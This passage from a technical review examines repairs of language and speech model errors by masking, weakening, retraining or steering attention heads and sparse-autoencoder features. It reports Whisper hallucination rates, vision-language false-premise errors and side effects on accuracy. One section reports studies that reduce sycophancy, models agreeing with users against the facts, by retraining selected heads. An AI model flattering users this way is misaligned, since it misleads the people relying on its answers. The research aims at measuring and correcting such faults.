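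These figures cover removals of up to half of a model's heads, so general damage probably accounts for much of them. Studdiford and Lupyan also define accuracy as the average margin, which measures only the net effect of a removal. A fall of 0.26 could mean that every answer weakened slightly, or that the removal repaired many answers but broke more.

### Invented speech in Whisper

The clearest measurements of a repair and the damage it does come from speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper models turn recordings into text, but they often write words when nobody is speaking. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on 8,732 short recordings of street music, air conditioners and other city noises. The correct transcript for each is blank, so any text counted as a hallucination. Whisper hallucinated on 99.97% of the clips, most often by writing "so". Conformer-CTC-Large,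 a recogniser with a different design, hallucinated on 13.52%.

The researchers masked the self-attention heads in Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, one at a time. Masking any one of eight heads lowered the hallucination rate, and masking head 1 lowered it most, by more than 30 points. They then masked combinations of these heads and checked for side effects by measuring word error rate on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded speech with an easier "clean" test set and a harder "other" one. Word error rate is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken.

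| Heads masked | Clips with invented speech | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 repaired the output for about three-quarters of the noise clips but raised the number of errors on clean speech by 68%. Masking head 0 as well made both results worse, although masking it alone had reduced hallucinations. Adding head 11 to the masked heads increased hallucinations when only head 1 was already masked, but when heads 1 and 6 were, it halved hallucinations and lowered the error rate on clean speech from 5.70% to 3.57%. As in GPT-2 small, the harm done by removing one head depends on which others have been removed.

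A "head" in this study is probably a group of 32 heads, one from each decoder layer. Whisper-large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 decoder layers, but the paper refers to 20 heads "in the decoder", numbered 0 to 19. When the researchers later retrain heads 1, 6 and 11, they specify those heads in each decoder layer. If the masking worked the same way, masking three numbers removes 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. There is no particular reason to expect heads with the same number in different layers to do the same job, so each group may well mix harmful heads with useful ones, which could explain some of the damage to speech recognition.

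The high starting rate also limits what the single-head results can show. A rate of 99.97% means Whisper gave a blank transcript for only three clips. The paper reports that masking any of the other 12 heads increased hallucinations and takes this as a sign that those heads are robust to noise, but the increase can have involved at most three clips. A masked head might also have contributed to the invented words without being needed for them, in which case the rate would have stayed near 100%.

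Wang and colleagues conclude that the three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations. However, they report no comparison with three randomly chosen heads, and silence improves the score, so any damage that makes the decoder write less will look like a repair. The single-head results partly address this. For most heads, masking that head alone did not lower the hallucination rate, so losing a twentieth of the decoder's self-attention heads does not automatically make Whisper write less, though losing three-twentieths might.

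### Retraining the heads instead

Wang and colleagues next tried retraining the three heads instead of removing them. They used 105 hours of noise paired with blank transcripts and left every other part of the model fixed. For comparison, they also trained the entire decoder on the same data.

| Part retrained | Clips with invented speech | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
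| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Whole decoder, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11, 3 epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

The whole-decoder result was a near-perfect repair on the noise clips, where the model invented speech just once. But its word error rate was 100% on both speech tests, the same score a model would get by leaving every transcript blank. The training data contained no speech, so the easiest thing to learn from it was to write nothing, and the model seems to have stopped hallucinating because it stopped transcribing.

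Retraining only the three heads for five epochs repaired more clips than masking them and added far fewer errors to transcripts of clean speech. If the measured rates carried over to a set of recordings with 10,000 words of clean speech and 100 separate stretches of noise, masking would prevent about 76 invented passages and add about 145 word errors. Retraining would prevent about 84 invented passages and add about 7 word errors.

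The condition at the start of this section suggests why. Masking removes the heads' entire contribution, on speech as well as on noise, while retraining can change their output on noise and keep most of their contribution on speech. Retraining only a small number of parameters probably helped too, because the rest of the decoder could not learn to output no text.

Wang and colleagues did not retrain three other heads for comparison, so the results do not show that heads 1, 6 and 11 were the right ones to retrain. Any small part of the decoder might have learned to recognise noise. They also used the same noise clips to choose the heads, decide on five epochs and measure the final hallucination rate, so the rate on new recordings could be higher. With further training, the error rate on clean speech began to rise more steeply.

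After retraining, the researchers checked for side effects only on LibriSpeech, which is a narrow test because it consists of people reading English books aloud. A model trained to output nothing for noise seems most likely to fail on faint speech, very short utterances or speech against a noisy background. The reported error rates would not reveal such failures if they were rare in LibriSpeech.

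### Heads shared between tasks

Whisper's heads affected both noise and speech. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how often components serve several tasks in this way. They used five language models of roughly two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

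For each prompt, they scored the model's attention heads and MLP blocks with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the cut on at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

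$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 20, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does.

Li and Subramani did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, then repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks. They also measured consistency, the share of the components selected on a single prompt that belong to the circuit for the whole task.

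| Units | Scoring method | Specificity gap | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were stable from prompt to prompt, but removing one harmed other tasks almost as much as its own. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps between own-task and other-task damage, of 1.6 and 6.9 points. Removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, so the circuits were not arbitrary collections of components.

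This result is a reason not to assume that removing components important to one task will affect only that task. It is limited evidence about attention heads, because MLP blocks may account for most of the effect. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up 51–74% of each circuit, but the circuits still contained a large share of the models' MLP blocks. On a typical addition prompt, the selected components in Llama-3.2-3B included 42 of its 672 heads and all 28 of its MLP blocks. Zeroing that many MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, regardless of what the heads do.

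Results from the Gemma models hint that heads are more specific. The gaps in these models were 13.1 and 13.7 points with RelP, whose circuits were somewhat more than half heads, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 points with EAP-IG. But the two methods differ in other ways, and the gaps in the Llama and Qwen models were within about a point of zero with RelP. A more direct test would remove only the heads in each circuit and leave the MLP blocks in place.

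Li and Subramani separated the components found only in one task's circuit from those shared with another task's circuit, using a stricter rule that a component had to appear on every prompt. For every task except addition, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component that appears in only one task's circuit may therefore still be needed for other tasks.

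In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared three attention heads. L4H10 attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, as many heads do when they have little to copy. L15H18 attended to whatever the task was about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI prompts. L9H21 divided its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. If L15H18 copies what it attends to, removing it to correct an addition error could also make the model worse at choosing names. The researchers looked only at where these heads attend and did not remove them individually.

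Two tasks may share heads because they need the same computation or because nearly every task needs those heads. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also take part in naming the colours of objects, and interpreted this as a sign that the two tasks use a common algorithm. Li and Subramani question that inference because they found large overlaps even between addition and science questions. The distinction helps an experimenter decide where to look for side effects, since removing a head that belongs to a shared algorithm would mainly put related tasks at risk, while removing a general-purpose head could affect almost any task.

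Neurons look like better targets because removing a task's neurons harmed that task far more than the others. But the important neurons change with the prompt. Only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical prompt belonged to the circuit for the whole task, so most neurons that an experimenter finds on one failing prompt may not matter on the next. Removing the common neurons still lowered accuracy on most tasks, but had no effect on IOI.

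A related experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why IOI is different. Removing the 256 features that were important on at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead removed the most important features for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. For a task like this, no fixed list of features would be enough, so an experimenter would have to choose which ones to remove for each prompt.

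## Can the error be repaired without the damage?

Permanently removing a head takes away its useful contributions along with its harmful ones. To be more selective, an experimenter can remove the head only when an error is likely, weaken it, retrain it, or change something smaller, such as a single learned feature.

### Removing heads only when a fault is likely

In the earlier example with 100 prompts, removing a head repaired 20 wrong answers and broke 30 right ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the prompts the model will get wrong and 10% of those it will get right. The experimenter then removes the head only on flagged prompts. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to what the head does, the removal repairs 18 answers and breaks 3. The detector needs a signal that is available before the model answers, and training it usually requires labelled examples.

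Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, built such a system for models that answer questions about pictures. These models often accept a false premise, for example when someone asks about the dog in a picture that shows only a cat. The researchers studied five models with seven to eight billion parameters. They ran each model on a question with a false premise and on a matching question without one, then copied one head's output from the second run into the first. They measured the change in

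$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{answer that follows the premise}) - \log p(\text{answer that fits the picture})$$

which is the margin with its sign reversed. If the copied output lowered $\mathcal{L}$ on average over 256 examples, the original output had been driving the model towards the false premise. If it raised $\mathcal{L}$, the head had been resisting the premise.

All five models had both driving and resisting heads. On average, the total driving effect was 1.51 times as large as the total resisting effect, but it was spread across more heads. The five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving effect, while the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting effect.

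The researchers then zeroed heads while the models answered 500 new questions. Zeroing the driving heads made every model follow false premises less often, and zeroing the resisting heads made every model follow them more often. Zeroing equal numbers of both gave rates in between. Zeroing random heads made little difference, but those heads came from all layers, while the driving heads are mostly in the middle and later ones. Jiang and colleagues had identified the driving heads with false premises about objects, but zeroing them also lowered the error rate for false premises about attributes and relations, by 3 to 32 points.

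Their conditional method, MACI, works as follows:

1. Before the model starts to answer, average the outputs of 40 resisting heads at the last token of the prompt.
2. Use a linear classifier to estimate from this average whether the question conflicts with the picture.
3. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, zero the driving heads (30 to 64 of them, depending on the model). Otherwise, change nothing.

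The classifier reads the resisting heads, which keeps it separate from the heads that the method removes, although the driving heads would have given a similarly good signal. It scored a conflicting question above a normal one 89–95% of the time.

The table gives the share of answers that followed a false premise, and accuracy on normal questions about the same pictures:

| Model | False premise followed: intact | Driving heads always removed | MACI | Normal accuracy: intact | MACI |
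|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83% | 22.50% | 24.10% | 78.18% | 77.73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51% | 25.93% | 26.39% | 74.68% | 74.60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39% | 22.43% | 26.24% | 71.85% | 69.95% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03% | 42.87% | 46.83% | 73.46% | 68.80% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35% | 66.13% | 67.58% | 63.39% | 56.90% |

MACI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on normal questions by less than half a point, but it lowered LLaVA-7B's by 6.5 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector may have flagged normal questions, or that the driving heads in some models also have useful functions.

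The table omits normal accuracy under permanent removal of the driving heads because the paper does not report it, even in the appendix. Jiang and colleagues write that the condition avoids the indiscriminate harm of permanent removal, but without that figure the benefit is unmeasured. The condition also limits the repair, since permanent removal reduced the error more than MACI did in every model. On a second benchmark, the average reduction was 12.4 points with permanent removal and 7.9 with MACI.

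Whether the repair is worthwhile also depends on how common false premises are. If MACI prevents the error on a share $B$ of conflicting questions and loses a share $C$ of correct answers on normal ones, it does more good than harm when the share of conflicting questions exceeds

$$q = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

This treats following a false premise and losing a correct answer as equally bad. For LLaVA-7B, $q$ is about 26% when DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the answers. When the appendix repeats the evaluation with Llama-3.3-70B as judge, LLaVA-7B's accuracy falls only from 62.09% to 60.64%, and $q$ drops to 6%. For Qwen3-VL, $q$ rises from 2% to 39% with the new judge. The two judges agreed fairly well on which answers followed the premise, but the accuracy losses are small enough for modest disagreements to change the conclusion.

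The error rate also doesn't measure whether the new answers are right, because an answer can reject the false premise and still be wrong. An overall rating of answer quality fell slightly in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth.

### Weakening a head

If a head keeps a share $s$ of its output, and contributions add up, its removal changes the margin only partly:

$$M_s = M - (1 - s)\,h$$

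The answer changes once the removed share of the head's output, $1 - s$, exceeds $M/h$. In the example with 100 prompts, the 20 wrong answers have a margin of −0.5 and a head contribution of −1.5, so they change once the experimenter removes more than a third of the output. The 30 right answers have a margin of +1.0 and a head contribution of +1.5, so they stay right until two-thirds is removed. Removing half gives all 50 prompts a margin of +0.25, which repairs the 20 errors without causing new ones.

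Partial ablation works only if the errors are corrected before the right answers become wrong. If the 30 right answers had margins of +0.3, they would become wrong once a fifth of the head's output was removed, and no ablation strength would repair the errors while keeping those answers right. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the margins for both kinds of prompt before choosing a strength.

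Researchers can also weaken a head's attention to only part of its input. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) reduced the attention weights that certain heads give to text in models that describe pictures. They multiplied those weights by $1 - \alpha$, then rescaled all the head's weights to sum to one. For example, if a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the system prompt and 0.4 on the picture, $\alpha = 0.6$ changes the shares to 0.375 and 0.625, so the head stays active but copies more from the picture.

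The best strength differed between models. For heads that focus on the system prompt, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.6$ in LLaVA and 0.4 in MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. In the last two, they changed only the heads' attention to text, and scores rose by 3 to 6 points on three versions of a test about which objects are in a picture. In LLaVA they also strengthened attention to parts of the picture, so weakening heads may not account for all of its larger gains.

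Switching off the wrong heads can make the error worse. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off 15% of the heads in every layer of LLaVA-7B. The hallucination rate roughly doubled when they switched off the heads that attended most to the picture. Switching off those that attended least reduced hallucinations, but it also shortened the descriptions and lowered their F1 score, which also penalises leaving out real objects. Part of the reduction may have come from the shorter length, since a shorter description has fewer chances to contain an invented object.

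Yang and colleagues argue that removing the worst heads in each layer also silences useful ones, because weak heads cluster in certain layers. The lowest-ranked head in a good layer may be working well. Their own method looks for layers whose attention is spread too thinly over the picture, and blends the attention of weak heads there with that of the layer's best head:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \gamma A_{\text{best}} + (1 - \gamma) A_{\text{old}}$$

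One method reportedly reduces hallucinations by up to 53%, with an 8% loss of speed. It makes a partial change only when a condition is met, so this result does not show whether the condition or the partial change prevents the damage.

Testing a weak intervention first can help in choosing the final strength. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the residual stream at several strengths and looked for a "clean" strength, one that moves the target answer without harming related knowledge or general abilities. They used random vectors to set the thresholds for all three effects. In their main study of 3,000 questions, the best method had a clean strength for 12.3% of them, against 8.9% for random vectors, so clean repairs were rare and many would have occurred by chance. But the effects at a very low strength predicted those at higher strengths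 fairly well, so a simple program could use them to choose a strength for each question or leave the model unchanged. The tests measured changes in the margin, so they do not show what the models would write when generating text freely.

### Retraining the heads

In Whisper, retraining the heads did much less damage than masking them. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) introduced a version of this retraining for sycophancy, called supervised pinpoint tuning. It ranks heads by their effect on sycophantic answers, retrains the highest-ranked ones and freezes everything else. In models where several heads share the same keys and values, it retrains only the chosen heads' query and output matrices, since changing a shared matrix would alter other heads too.

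*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated this on a model with 576 heads, choosing 32 by path patching. Zeroing those 32 gave a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 for 32 random heads, which suggests that path patching found heads that matter for this fault. Retraining the chosen heads cut sycophancy from 24% to 3% on one test, and accuracy rose. On another test, sycophancy fell from 26.6% to 19.0%, but the change was not statistically significant.

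Retraining needs examples of what the model should keep doing as well as what it should stop doing. Without them, even a small set of trainable heads may learn a shortcut, such as disagreeing with every user. Retraining also changes the model permanently, whereas an experimenter can switch off a detector or a scaling factor at any time.

### Steering learned features in Whisper

A head often does several jobs, so a smaller unit may be easier to change without side effects. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), for example, uses sparse-autoencoder features to find MLP neurons that predict sycophancy, and retrains only those neurons.

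Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, changed features without any retraining of Whisper. They worked in the encoder, the part that processes the sound. In Whisper-large-v3, the method works like this:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into 10,240 features, of which 50 are active at a time.
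2. A classifier learns from noise recordings which features predict that Whisper will treat noise as speech. The researchers keep the ten most predictive.
3. They push those features away from hallucination and convert the result back into an activation.

The third step changes the features $z$ to

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z$$

where $s$ is −1 for a feature that predicts hallucination, +1 for one that predicts its absence, and 0 for the rest. The vector $\bar z$ holds each feature's average activity, so the size of each push suits the feature, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength.

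Aparin and colleagues compared this with the masking and retraining of decoder heads in Calm-Whisper:

| Method | City-noise clips with invented speech | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.98% | 2.11% | 4.02% |
| Masking three groups of heads | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Retraining those heads | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Steering the raw activation | 90.21% | 4.11% | 6.73% |
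| Steering features, last encoder layer | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
| Steering features, two layers | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |

Steering features in the last layer prevented less invented speech than masking the heads, but did less harm to transcripts. Steering them in two layers prevented more invented speech than masking, but did more harm to transcripts. Retraining the heads had the best results of the repairs in all three columns, though the unaltered model had lower word error rates.

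However, the first column mixes two measures. Calm-Whisper counted any text as a hallucination, while Aparin and colleagues counted clips that Whisper's confidence thresholds would accept as speech. The comparison favours Calm-Whisper in one respect, because it chose its heads using the test clips, whereas Aparin and colleagues chose their features and settings using other recordings.

Steering damaged Chinese transcription much more than English. Steering the last layer raised the share of wrong characters from 9.3% to 42.9% on one set of Chinese recordings and from 10.5% to 39.3% on another. Part of the harm came from the autoencoder, since passing activations through it without steering raised the error rates to about 19% and 21% on average across layers. The researchers think the likely reason is that its training data contained no Chinese speech. Calm-Whisper's published tests cover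 only English, so they don't show whether masking heads would do less damage to Chinese.

Intervening on smaller units, such as individual features, can still damage the model if done in the wrong place. In Whisper-small, steering 25 features in the first encoder layer eliminated invented speech on the city-noise clips, but it raised the word error rate on clean English speech to 124%, meaning the transcripts had more errors than the speech had words.

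The amount of damage depends on the model as well as the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three methods of unlearning, which means making a model forget something. Models whose internal representations overlapped less lost less of their other knowledge when they forgot the target.

### Is the cause the best place for the repair?

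Repairing a model at the component that causes the error seems natural. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assumption about facts in GPT-J. The researchers used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. They then inserted a false fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where restoration helps most.

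Across 652 facts, tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. These edits succeeded so often in every layer except the last that there was little variation for tracing to predict. But with other editing methods and goals, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add.

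Their experiments mostly wrote new information into MLP weights, which is quite different from removing a harmful head. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a closer test on attention heads. They chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best let classifiers tell true answers from false ones. A simple intervention, adding a fixed vector to each head's output, made the model more truthful when applied to these heads than to random ones. When the researchers optimised the intervention, 16 random heads worked just as well, as did 5 of the 24 single heads they tried at random.

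Optimisation can write a correction almost anywhere, so a successful optimised edit is poor evidence that the fault lay in the edited head. Removing a head is less open to this problem because it adds no tailored correction. Wang and Veitch also chose their heads by what a classifier could read from them, so their experiment doesn't show how heads chosen by ablation would compare.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the layers identified by tracing closely matched the best layers for editing in the model LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but much less well in Dream (0.33). *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested the same intervention on sign errors in five models, subtracting a direction associated with minus signs at the late layers that write the sign. This changed 4% to 93% of the held-out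 wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi-4 had the most sharply localised errors and was the hardest to change. About 15 of its layers write the sign, and on one task its median lead for the wrong sign was 17.8 logits, so weakening a few layers was not enough.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation but argues that researchers often look at the wrong stage. It proposes editing the layers that look up a fact instead of the later components that extract it, because a fact left in the residual stream could still reach the output by another route. The same reasoning favours repairing the component that made a mistake over removing a head that copies it, but the repair could affect every other computation that uses that component.

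The question is hard to settle partly because nobody knows for certain where a trained model stores a piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) specifies which parameters will store certain facts before the model is trained on those facts, so researchers can check the parameters a method selects against a known location.

Testing a weak version of a repair may be more informative than locating the error's cause more precisely. Jing and colleagues found that measures of where information is located added little to their forecasts, while the response to a weak intervention was the most useful signal. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, found no low-effort measurement that predicted whether a localised edit would beat ordinary training on examples. It suggests starting with repairs that take less effort and are easier to undo: simplifying the software around the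 model, then changing the prompt, then steering the model only when a detector signals a fault, and editing weights last.

### What a repair report should contain

A report on a repair should cover at least four groups of cases. In the example of the observer who turns round in a room, they might be:

| Cases | Example |
|---|---|
| The target error | The prompt on which the model answers "clock" instead of "receiver" |
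| Held-out cases of the error | New rooms, objects and wordings on which the model loses track of the turns |
| Unrelated tasks | Arithmetic, translation and ordinary text |
| Cases where the removed behaviour is wanted | Descriptions in which the observer really does end up facing the clock |

Hase and colleagues used three scores that cover part of this list. The first measures whether an edit changed the intended answer, the second whether the change carries over to paraphrases, and the third whether similar facts stayed the same. For instance, if an edit makes the model stop placing Paris in France, the model should still place Marseille there.

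The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the minus-sign direction corrected many wrong minus signs, but it also changed 131 of 138 correct ones. It had weakened the model's tendency to write a minus sign, whether or not one belonged there. Without the test on correct minus signs, the repair would have looked precise, because the subtraction left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged on one task and random directions of the same size had almost no effect in any model.

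For each group, the report should give the numbers of answers repaired and broken, next to the same counts for the intact model, for random heads and for any simpler version of the repair. MACI's simpler version is permanent removal, so the report should include the missing accuracy figure for it. A report on MACI would also need questions where the model ought to rely on the text. For example, if a user writes that the dog in a picture is called Rex and then asks for the dog's name, the answer is in the question, not the picture. Jiang and colleagues' normal questions do not test such cases, for which the model may need the heads that favour the text.
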